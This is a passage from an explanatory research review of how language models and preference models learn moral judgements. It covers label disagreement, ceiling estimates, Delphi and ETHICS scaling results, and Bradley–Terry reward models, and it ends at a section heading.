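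High scores limit how many labels can be wrong. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on short ETHICS scenarios. With the best prompt for each model, GPT-4.1 scored 96% and the others scored between 92% and 94%. If a share η of the labels were wrong at random, no model could be expected to score above 1 − η, so at most about 4% of these labels would be wrong. The limit would not hold if models and labellers tended to make the same mistakes. Either way, wrong labels could account for much of the few points these models miss, so small differences between strong models on ETHICS mean little.

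### Estimating the best attainable score

Voters on a contested story may all be giving honest, considered answers, so there may be no wrong labels to correct, but a model still cannot match everyone. Lourie and colleagues use a method they call BEST to estimate the highest score possible given this disagreement. They imagine an oracle that knows what share of the community would give each answer but not how the actual voters voted. People's own scores are a poor ceiling because each person gives their own opinion, while the oracle can always give the most common answer.

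Nobody knows the oracle's shares, so the method works them out from the votes:

1. Treat the votes on each story as random draws from that story's unknown true shares.
2. Assume that the true shares vary between stories according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over shares that add up to one. Choose the member of the family that makes all the observed votes most likely.
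3. For each story, combine this distribution with the story's own votes to find which true shares are plausible.
4. Draw one plausible set of shares for every story, let the oracle answer with them, and score it against the real votes. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

The distribution from step 2 acts like a few extra votes. If it adds one vote for each of two answers, and five real voters all choose the same answer, the estimated share for that answer is 6/7, or 86%. The estimate should be below 100% because five people can easily agree by chance on a question that divides a larger group.

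In simulations resembling the Anecdotes, BEST came within 0.6% of the oracle's true score on all three measures. With only three votes per story, the error reached 3.1% on one measure.

These simulations assumed that people vote independently, but Reddit users may not, since they can read other comments before replying. In a randomised experiment with 2,159 people, Chen and colleagues asked for a verdict, showed some participants how the forum had voted, and then asked again. Of those shown the votes, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about other people's views. If voters follow the crowd, the votes look more unanimous than people's private opinions, and BEST will be too high for those opinions.

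BEST could help distinguish a high error floor from a small scaling exponent. A researcher could estimate the floor from the annotators' votes alone, subtract it from the model's error, and see how fast the rest falls as the training set grows.

### How far models were from the ceiling

Lourie and colleagues scored models with macro-F1 and cross-entropy. For a single answer, such as "the author was wrong", F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 averages this over all the answers, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts the spread of votes, by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each vote. Lower is better, but even the oracle scores 0.69 on an evenly split question and 0.33 on one split 90 to 10.

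Scruples also includes Dilemmas, a set of 10,000 pairs of short actions. Paid workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. For example, all five workers said that telling a mother and grandmother to quiet a toddler in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. The table gives test results for both parts of Scruples, with the best model of the time in the second row.

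| | Stories: macro-F1 | Stories: cross-entropy | Pairs: macro-F1 | Pairs: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.216 | 1.086 | 0.720 | 0.606 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all votes | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

Disagreement explains only part of the models' trouble with the stories. On the stories in the development set, which Lourie and colleagues used for tuning, always predicting the overall vote shares would give a cross-entropy of about 1.13. RoBERTa reached 1.03 and BEST was 0.74, so RoBERTa covered roughly a quarter of the distance from that baseline to BEST. On the pairs, it covered about 60% of the distance from an even guess to BEST. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models could learn simple ethical judgements but struggled to follow complicated narratives.

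Later models have not clearly closed the gap. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the five-answer stories, with 65.6% accuracy. A model that always blamed the other person would have matched the majority on about 67% of the original test stories, as the macro-F1 of 0.161 for such a baseline suggests. However, Thomas and colleagues used a smaller sample, which may have a different mix of answers. They also only prompted their models, with at most five examples, whereas RoBERTa had trained on more than 27,000 stories. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because a model loses points for trying the rarer answers.

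*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) measured cross-entropy on the pairs. GPT-4o scored 0.669, which is worse than BERT's score in 2020 and barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving each answer a 50% probability. Three smaller models scored about 0.67 to 0.70 after fine-tuning. GPT-4o probably scored badly because it was overconfident, usually putting about 90% of its probability on one answer however divided people were. Lourie and colleagues had corrected their models' confidence on separate data before scoring them. A model can therefore be good at picking the majority answer but bad at predicting how many people will reject it.

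Without several ratings per item, nobody can tell how much of a low score comes from annotator disagreement. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to rate situations from Social Chemistry 101 on its scale from very bad to very good. Each model matched the label only 50 to 57% of the time, though one of them, GPT-5, scored 98.8% at choosing the moral action in Moral Stories. Two careful people could easily differ over whether something is bad or very bad, but a single rating does not show how often they would.

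### Why people disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who either considers an item carefully or flips a coin. If 20% of answers are coin flips and careful people all agree, 10% of labels are wrong. Collecting more labels for each item soon gives the right majority, but not the right share of people who prefer each response. If 80% of careful people prefer one response, the share of labels favouring it will settle at 74%, because the coin flips split evenly.

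Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. They add that annotators may legitimately prefer different responses, so some of this apparent noise may be real disagreement. They propose checking annotators against their own answers instead of an expert's. The experiment by Chen and colleagues provides a rough version of this check. Of the participants who gave a verdict twice without learning how others had voted, only 5.3% changed it or became less confident. Slips are therefore unlikely to explain a 70 to 30 split, although people asked twice within minutes may remember their first answer.

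Another way to find annotators' mistakes is to ask them to explain their labels. In the textual inference dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, four annotators explained each of their labels and later judged whether each explained label, their own and the others', was valid. An annotator who later rejects their own label probably made a mistake. If the other annotators accept a label they did not choose, the sentence probably has more than one reasonable reading.

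Vague descriptions cause a different kind of disagreement, because readers picture different events. One person takes "arriving late" to mean five minutes late and another takes it to mean two hours. More labels would show how many people picture each, but only a clearer description would reduce the disagreement.

Missing context works in a similar way. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, but it would not be wrong for a firefighter rescuing someone. Thomas and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios in which a small edit can reverse the verdict, such as lighting a cigarette when getting into a taxi or when getting out. In Scruples, 2.1% of votes are requests for more information, which is a minimum estimate of this problem because many voters presumably guess instead. Adding the missing fact should move votes towards one side and so lower the error floor. But a longer story also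 gives people more to weigh, so extra detail could create new disagreements.

When people have different values, neither more labels nor more detail will make them agree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about special privileges for Malays and indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Asking another 10,000 people would only make these figures more precise. Knowing a respondent's ethnicity or region helps much more in predicting their answer, since 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Someone who guessed that a Malay respondent supported the privileges would be wrong about 27% of the time, compared with about half the time if they knew nothing about the respondent.

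### Random noise at different amounts of data

Random mistakes in training labels usually increase the amount of data a model needs without limiting what it can learn. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. They could do this because the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits. The correct digit gets about 10.9% of the labels for an image and each wrong one about 9.9%, and a network can learn from that difference if it sees enough images. The networks needed larger training sets when the labels were noisier.

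In 2022, Yamini Bansal and colleagues studied how noise affects the scaling curve in machine translation. They added random noise to the training data, trained models on different amounts of this data, and found that the scaling exponent hardly changed. They concluded that more data can make up for somewhat noisier data, which agrees with the theory of random label flips.

These experiments used digits and translations, and the result should carry over to moral labels only to the extent that the mistakes are random, like coin flips. The leniency that Balagopalan and colleagues found in people judging rule-breaking isn't random. It pushes most labels the same way, so a model trained on more of them would learn the leniency more accurately. A researcher could test this directly with Scruples by training on different numbers of stories, with one, three or all of the votes for each, and measuring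 the exponent each time.

Noise in the test labels instead raises the floor of the measured error curve, even if the model's true error keeps falling at the same rate.

### Training on soft labels

Lourie and colleagues used the same stories and pairs to compare training on majority votes with training on soft labels, which keep the share of people who gave each answer. With soft labels, RoBERTa's cross-entropy on the development set fell from 1.043 to 1.027 for stories and from 0.578 to 0.570 for pairs, closing about 5% and 10% of the remaining gap to BEST. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on the stories rose more, from 0.278 to 0.346, but BERT's fell slightly.

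They also tried counting every vote as a separate training example. For RoBERTa on the stories, this was no better than using the majority, probably because stories with thousands more votes than others dominated the training. Another method has the model predict a range of plausible vote shares. An ordinary model might give an answer a probability of 50% either because it predicts an even split or because it predicts that everyone will agree but not on which answer. The range distinguishes these cases because it is narrow in the first and wide in the second. This method's cross-entropy was about the same as with ordinary soft labels.

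Each comparison used a single amount of training data, so it cannot show whether soft labels change the exponent. The gains were also too small to suggest that majority voting was the main obstacle.

### Predicting individual annotators

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has tested such methods on shared data. The 2021 edition mixed language tasks with image classification. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language, the competition's closest topics to morality. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on that edition, left open whether it helps to model individual annotators or groups of them. The 2025 edition, which Leonardelli and colleagues describe, covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and textual inference, and asked teams to predict both the distribution of labels and each annotator's answer.

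The table compares the best system for predicting individual annotators' responses with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rated on scales, the figures are the average distance between the prediction and the annotator's rating, as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Task | Number of annotators | Error of commonest label | Error of best system |
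|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Textual inference | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |

The large gains on the last two tasks may be partly due to the annotators' written explanations, which the leading systems also used. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was hard because so many people had labelled it. But the sarcasm data had more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), and the best system still cut the error by a third. Perhaps some people rate everything as more sarcastic than others do, and a model can learn this from a few examples. If some people are similarly strict about rudeness, a few of their judgements might greatly improve a model's predictions of the rest.

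All three leading teams predicted each annotator's answers, then pooled these predictions to estimate the overall spread of answers. One team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), showed a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Another, the winning team, found that such examples helped a great deal, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. However, a team using the smaller RoBERTa model benefited from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

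Having few annotators per item also limits how well a system can score at predicting the spread of their judgments. On irony, the best system's estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Each item had only about five annotators. If 70% of all people would call a reply ironic, the share among five of them will differ from 70% by about 17 points on average, so even a correct prediction of 70% would be scored as off by that much. More annotators per test item would reduce this part of the error without any change to the model.

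The competition also tested systems only on annotators whose labels they had seen in training. A chatbot often has to judge what a stranger would find rude, and without any of that person's labels, it has to go back to predicting the spread of opinion among people in general.

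## Experiments that train models on more moral examples

Repeated votes can help researchers estimate the lowest error a model could reach on moral questions. To measure how quickly error falls towards that minimum, they have to train the same model on different amounts of data. The best-known experiment of this kind used Delphi and its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank.

### Delphi

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of the language model T5-11B with extra training on commonsense questions. Google had pretrained T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, on general text. Common sense helps because a model can hardly judge whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has learned that sockets are dangerous.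 The researchers then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements.

The Norm Bank has two main kinds of item. A free-form item describes an action, such as ignoring a phone call, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual). A yes/no item contains a moral claim, which Delphi accepts or rejects.

To measure the effect of more data, Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model, T5-large (about 770 million parameters), on 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the training items. Accuracy rose steadily from 86.9% with 0.1% of the data (about 1,400 items) to 93.2% with all of it (about 1.4 million items), and had not obviously levelled off.

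A larger model also helped. When Jiang and colleagues counted "good" and "discretionary" as one answer, T5-large got 8.5% of free-form items wrong and T5-11B got 6.7%. On yes/no items, the error fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. T5-11B has about 14 times as many parameters, so both improvements correspond to a model-size exponent of 0.09 to 0.10 if the lowest reachable error is zero.

When the models had to distinguish all three answers, however, the error fell only from 20.0% to 19.6%. Jiang and colleagues note that the line between good and discretionary is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good but has little moral weight. If the labellers drew this line inconsistently, a larger model could not learn where it was.

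The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. Jiang and colleagues trained T5-large on the 7% of situations that had no added circumstances, such as "speaking". They also trained it on a random 1% of the data, which included fuller situations such as "speaking loudly in a library". Training on the random set gave higher accuracy (89.7%, compared with 87.1%), although the set was a seventh of the size. This is partly because most test situations also had added circumstances, and the training set of bare actions had no examples of how circumstances change a moral judgment.

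### The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues concluded that general pretraining leaves language models with little moral knowledge and that developers need to teach it explicitly. They reported 92.8% accuracy for Delphi, while GPT-3 and GPT-4, prompted without examples, reached 60.2% and 79.5%. Both GPT models are long out of date. Thomas and colleagues found that the later GPT-4.1 scored 96% on short ETHICS scenarios, a type of item that the Norm Bank also contains.

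The comparison was uneven even at the time, because Delphi's 92.8% is the share of its written answers that human raters found plausible, whereas GPT-3's 60.2% comes from automatic marking of the category it chose. With automatic marking of yes/no items, Delphi scored 98.0% and GPT-3 68.1%. GPT-3's score rose to 82.2% when the prompt included 30 examples. Thirty examples can hardly teach a moral code, so GPT-3 probably lost many points because its answers did not follow the dataset's conventions.

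### The implied scaling exponent

Between the smallest and largest training sets, the number of items grew 1,000-fold and T5-large's error fell from 13.1% to 6.8%. With an error floor of zero, the scaling exponent is

α = ln(13.1 / 6.8) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.095

With a floor of 5%, the reducible error falls from 8.1 to 1.8 percentage points, and the exponent is more than twice as large:

α = ln(8.1 / 1.8) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.22

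The scaling formula has three unknowns (E, A and α), so two measurements cannot determine them. Every row of this table fits both measurements exactly.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Error with 1% of the data | Error with 10% | Error with ten times the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 | 10.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 3% | 0.14 | 10.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 6% | 0.32 | 9.4% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

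The predictions for 1% of the data differ by only about one percentage point. To choose between the rows, a researcher would have to measure the errors in the middle of the curve to within a few tenths of a point, and repeat the training with different random subsets, since a lucky subset could easily shift the error by that much.

The test of added circumstances may provide a third measurement, because a model trained on a random 1% of its data had an error of 10.3%. That matches a floor of 3% and an exponent of 0.14. But Jiang and colleagues evaluated this model on 98,627 items, almost exactly the number of free-form items in the test set. The 93.2% accuracy for the full dataset seems to include the easier yes/no items too, since it equals the average of T5-large's scores on the two kinds, weighted by the number of items of each kind. If the 10.3% leaves out the yes/no items, the error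 on both kinds together would be lower, which would suggest a higher floor.

Averaging the scores of Delphi, the larger model, in the same way gives an error of about 5.2%, so disagreement among labellers can account for an error floor no higher than that. T5-large might still have a higher floor because it is smaller.

The Norm Bank's many variants of the same judgement also affect the exponents. Each rule from Social Chemistry 101 appears about five times in the full set, but rarely more than once in a random 0.1% sample. If the model learned nothing from the extra variants, the number of useful judgements grew about 200-fold rather than 1,000-fold, which would raise the two exponents from 0.095 and 0.22 to 0.12 and 0.28.

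A more informative experiment would count separate judgements and train models of two sizes on several random subsets at each data size. It would also need an error floor estimated from people's votes and a comparable non-moral task.

### How these exponents compare with others

The table lists Delphi's two exponents alongside those that Hestness and colleagues measured. It also includes a 2020 result from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who measured how a language model's predictions improve as its training text grows.

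| Task | Exponent for amount of data |
|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.31 |
| Speech recognition (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.30 |
| Norm Bank, assuming a 5% floor | 0.22 |
| Translation (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.13 |
| Norm Bank, assuming no floor | 0.095 |
| Predicting text (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 |
| Predicting the next word (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.07 |

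Both values for the Norm Bank fall within the range for ordinary tasks. But that range is wide, and moral judgement could be near the bottom or at the top of it, depending on the floor, which is uncertain.

The figures for the Norm Bank and for text are both 0.095, but this is a coincidence, because the Norm Bank figure is for error and Kaplan and colleagues measured cross-entropy. If the probability a model gives to the right answer on a yes/no question rises from 60% to 90%, the cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the error stays the same because the model was already right.

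Pretraining makes the comparison even harder. Hestness and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas T5-large was pretrained. Its error therefore started low, and the cases it still got wrong may have been the difficult ones. This could make its curve shallower even if moral concepts are no harder to learn than others.

### Fine-tuning on ETHICS

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on ETHICS. They reported results on a standard test and on a "hard" test, filtered to remove items that models could answer from superficial clues. The table gives averages over the five parts of ETHICS. Random guessing would score about 24%, because in three parts a model earns credit only if it gets a whole group of related items right.

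| Model | Approximate parameters | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 56.1% | 27.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 68.0% | 44.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 223 million | 71.0% | 47.9% |

BERT-large was three times the size of BERT-base but scored only 4.5 points more on the standard test. RoBERTa-large, which has almost the same size and design as BERT-large and was trained on the same moral examples, scored 12 points more than BERT-large on the standard test and 16 more on the hard one. The main difference was that its developers had pretrained it for longer and on about ten times as much text. This suggests that general text contributed a great deal to moral judgement, but the experiment gives no data exponent because it didn't vary the number of moral examples.

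Recent scores are much higher. Alizadeh and colleagues tested models on 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS. With a method that uses no human labels, Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified about 94% of the justice and duty items, and the much smaller Mistral-7B did so for 96% of the commonsense items.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because Alizadeh and colleagues scored each item separately, whereas the 2020 test of RoBERTa-large scored items in groups of four and gave credit only when all four were right. On justice, RoBERTa-large got 56.7% of groups right. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got about 87% of single items right (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57). The fair comparison on justice is therefore between roughly 87% and 94%, so the error rate still fell by roughly half.

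### When twice the data gave a lower score

A fine-tuning experiment in Chinese shows how easily a test of data scaling can mislead. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected 257,609 rules of thumb, such as "Do not sell drugs online". Given individual rules, an AI model wrote questions that a user might ask in a related situation. The same model then answered each question without seeing the rule. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on these questions and answers and tested it on CMoralEval, a Chinese multiple-choice test of moral judgement. Qwen3-8B had scored 81.50% before the training.

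The table shows accuracy for two amounts of data and two numbers of passes through it. An update is one adjustment of the model's parameters.

| Training examples | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.55% (313 updates) | 84.86% (626 updates) |
| 10,000 | 85.20% (625 updates) | 81.98% (1,250 updates) |

With two passes in each run, the model trained on twice as much data scored almost three points lower, but it also received twice as many updates. In the two runs with about 625 updates, the model trained on the larger dataset scored slightly higher, 85.20% to 84.86%.

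That lead means little, because each cell of the table comes from a single run. When Wu and colleagues repeated the one-pass run on 5,000 examples with other random seeds, they got 86.74% and 85.97%, so chance alone can move the score by more than a point. The only clear result is that the longest training did badly. A fair test would use separate examples to choose the best time to stop training for each amount of data. Jiang and colleagues did this when they trained Delphi.

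The type of example had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues made another set of 5,000 questions by giving the AI model the name of an abstract value instead of a concrete rule. Over three runs, Qwen3-8B averaged 83.12% after training on these questions and 86.09% after training on the rule-based ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the value-based questions lowered its score from 62.89% to 53.13%, while training on the rule-based ones raised it to 65.95%. The value-based questions were also more alike, so the models may have had less to learn from them.

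### Moral judgements without moral labels

If a model has already picked up moral distinctions from general text, labels may only show it which distinction the developer wants. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this idea on four pretrained models with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method assigns "true" or "false" to a set of moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", without any answers from people:

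1. Give random labels to a few claims.
2. Propose a label for another claim, or a new label for an earlier one.
3. Score the whole set by how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. Occasionally keep one that lowers it, so that the search does not get stuck.

On 2,024 yes/no claims from the Norm Bank, each model's self-made labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B about the claims directly, it did barely better than guessing. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on the self-made labels worked slightly better than on human labels.

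On ETHICS, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of weighing consequences. People may also find it harder to agree on the answers to these items. One item compares a game of hide and seek in which a younger brother giggles throughout with one that tires him out enough to take a nap without whining.

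These results are good evidence that pretraining supplies much of what models need to predict moral labels. But the models may have memorized some of the answers, since both datasets were on the internet for years before developers trained these models. Large numbers of human labels may still help. Delphi got 98% of yes/no claims right after training on hundreds of thousands of them, although part of its advantage may come from learning patterns specific to the people and templates that produced the dataset.

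### When moral distinctions appear during pretraining

Researchers can also study what pretraining contributes by examining copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, did this with 37 early copies of OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each copy, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish two kinds of sentence using the model's internal values. The table shows when average probe accuracy first reached 70%. A thousand training steps covered about two billion tokens (words or parts of words).

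| Distinction | Example pair | Accuracy from word counts alone | Step at which the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | She "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative tone | "Excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning from context | Giving the last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
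| Grammar | "Handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The moral words came first, but this does not show that models learn morality before grammar. The order exactly matches how well a classifier could do just by counting words. The gap between moral context and grammar is also too small to interpret. When Reblitz-Richardson split the moral sentences into training and test sets in four different ways, the probe reached 70% at step 4,000 for two of the splits and at step 7,000 for the other two.

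Another test gives better evidence that the model used context. The moral sentences came in four types, in which the verdict changed with the motive, the target, the consequence or people's roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their key words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier based on word counts. Accuracy in the early copies had reached about 82% by step 9,000, after less than 1% of the full training text. The model did not need an unusually large amount of text, at least for this kind of distinction.

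Reblitz-Richardson also gave a very early copy of the model extra training on either fairy tales and fables, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or writing by Charles Darwin. The best probe accuracy for moral words was between 74% and 75% in all three cases, so the explicitly moral text had no advantage over Darwin. However, each extra text had no more than half a million tokens, and the model had already been trained on about two billion.

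The one effect of training on the repeated statements was that it took less random noise in the model's internal values to make the probe fail. This was partly because those values had become smaller. After correcting for that, the remaining effect was only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined moral distinctions in finished pretrained models. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The paper reports that all seven models it tested separated text about each foundation from other text before any chatbot training. However, the threshold for separation was low, requiring only a score above 55% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

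### Learning that does not carry over

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that more moral examples bring almost no improvement. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, they trained BERT to identify which moral foundation a situation involves and, as a comparison, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They increased the training set for each task from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on the reviews rose towards 100%. Accuracy at identifying moral foundations did not improve on situations from Social Chemistry 101 and improved only slightly on a collection of chatbot conversations.

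Liu and colleagues argue that moral categories group situations whose wording has little in common. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong to the authority foundation in their data. Learning which words tend to occur together gives a model little basis for putting these in the same category, so it may need a close match in its training set to classify a new case.

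The experiment does not establish that moral learning has this problem, which would be serious. Naming a foundation is different from judging whether an act is wrong. People who agree that the party incident was wrong might well disagree about whether it concerns authority or care. Such disagreement would set a high floor on error, and a model already at that floor would have a flat curve. Liu and colleagues did not match the two tasks for how much people disagree about the answers. The film review curve is also puzzling, since the standard version of that dataset has only about 67,000 training examples and BERT usually scores around 93% on it.

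They also checked whether the training examples that most resembled each test case inside a fine-tuned model had the same moral foundation as that case. The examples often had a different one. But even for film reviews, only about half of the closest examples had the same label as the test case, roughly what chance would give, so the result does not show that moral categories differ from others.

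Delphi generalized better to new cases, though imperfectly. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added details could change the verdict, such as mowing the lawn at night "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the best version of GPT-3. Delphi's training also helped with related tasks. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, Delphi did better than the models it was built from, with relative gains ranging from 2.5% to 100.9%.

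High accuracy on such cases does not show which principles a model follows. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences would agree, but so would someone who thinks both acts are wrong. To separate these views, they adapted a psychological questionnaire on utilitarianism. Delphi agreed with every scenario about giving everyone's welfare equal weight and with none that involved harming someone for a greater good. Adding more examples on which both views agree would not have shown this.

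Average accuracy can also hide rare mistakes. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and it rejected 1.3% of them. They then collected corrected answers to about 78,000 questions the public had asked Delphi, many about race and gender, and added them to the training data. After this, Delphi rejected only 0.7% of the statements, but its accuracy on free-form Norm Bank items hardly changed, from 93.5% to 93.4%. A scaling curve for Norm Bank accuracy would have shown no benefit from the new examples.

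## Preference models trained on more data and at larger sizes

The Norm Bank's labels record whether people find an act acceptable. Chatbot developers more often ask people to choose the better of two responses. Researchers have collected tens of millions of these choices and used them to train preference models, also called reward models, with 13 million to 72 billion parameters. The scaling curves therefore cover a much wider range of model sizes than the Delphi experiment did.

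### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the logistic function to the difference between two responses' scores. If a preference model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5, the difference is 1, so it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The loss on this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice, which is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

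Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. With a score difference of 3, the loss is 0.05 when the model is right and 3.05 when it is wrong. The average loss can therefore rise even if the model ranks as many pairs correctly as before.

A preference model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. The model can therefore learn that one insult is milder than another without learning that both are unacceptable.

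People also choose responses for many reasons unrelated to morality, such as accuracy, clarity or length. A model can become much better at predicting preferences by learning to spot broken code, and it can do badly because it scores long answers higher than people would. Scaling curves for preference models are therefore only partial evidence about moral concepts, though they do show how models learn from judgements that often can't be checked against a correct answer.

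### Early experiments with ranked and binary tasks

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on several tasks, including all five parts of ETHICS. It compared preference modelling, which uses the better and the worse response, with imitation learning, which trains a model only to reproduce the better one.

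Preference modelling did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. It made little difference on tasks with a right and a wrong answer. The moral tasks included both kinds. The utilitarian part of ETHICS, which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, showed the large advantage, as did judging summaries and choosing the most sensible continuation of a story. The other four parts showed little difference, as did checking whether code works. In these experiments, the form of the labels predicted the effect of size better than whether the task was moral. But only three tasks had graded answers, and the experiments compared training methods, not scaling exponents.

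Askell and colleagues also trained models on votes from public forums and on reverted vandalism from Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on the target tasks. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, this extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. It worked better when the models learned only to separate good texts from bad ones than when they learned a full ranking, by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a new task often ranks texts differently, so a model that has learned one ranking has to unlearn part of it.

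### Helpful and harmless responses

A few months later, many of the same Anthropic researchers reported on preferences about helpfulness and harm in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

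For helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed this formula, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000)

With natural logarithms, ten times as many comparisons add about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and ten times as many parameters add about 1.6. This linear trend cannot continue indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It is also consistent with quite different scaling exponents, depending on the error floor. At 100 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 31.5% with 8,000 comparisons and 28% with 80,000, which implies a data exponent of 0.05 if the floor is zero and 0.16 if it is 20%. A high floor is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons.

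The trends were less regular when Bai and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data. But the strangest curve came from a dataset of preferences between summaries, where performance changed sharply between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Judging summaries has little to do with morality, so an irregular curve does not show that a concept is moral.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models handled a mixture of the two better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight, the error on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. A request for a robbery plan looks quite different from a request for an essay plan, so a large enough model can learn when each standard applies. Pooled votes from people with different values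 often contain no similar sign of which standard applies.

### WorldPM

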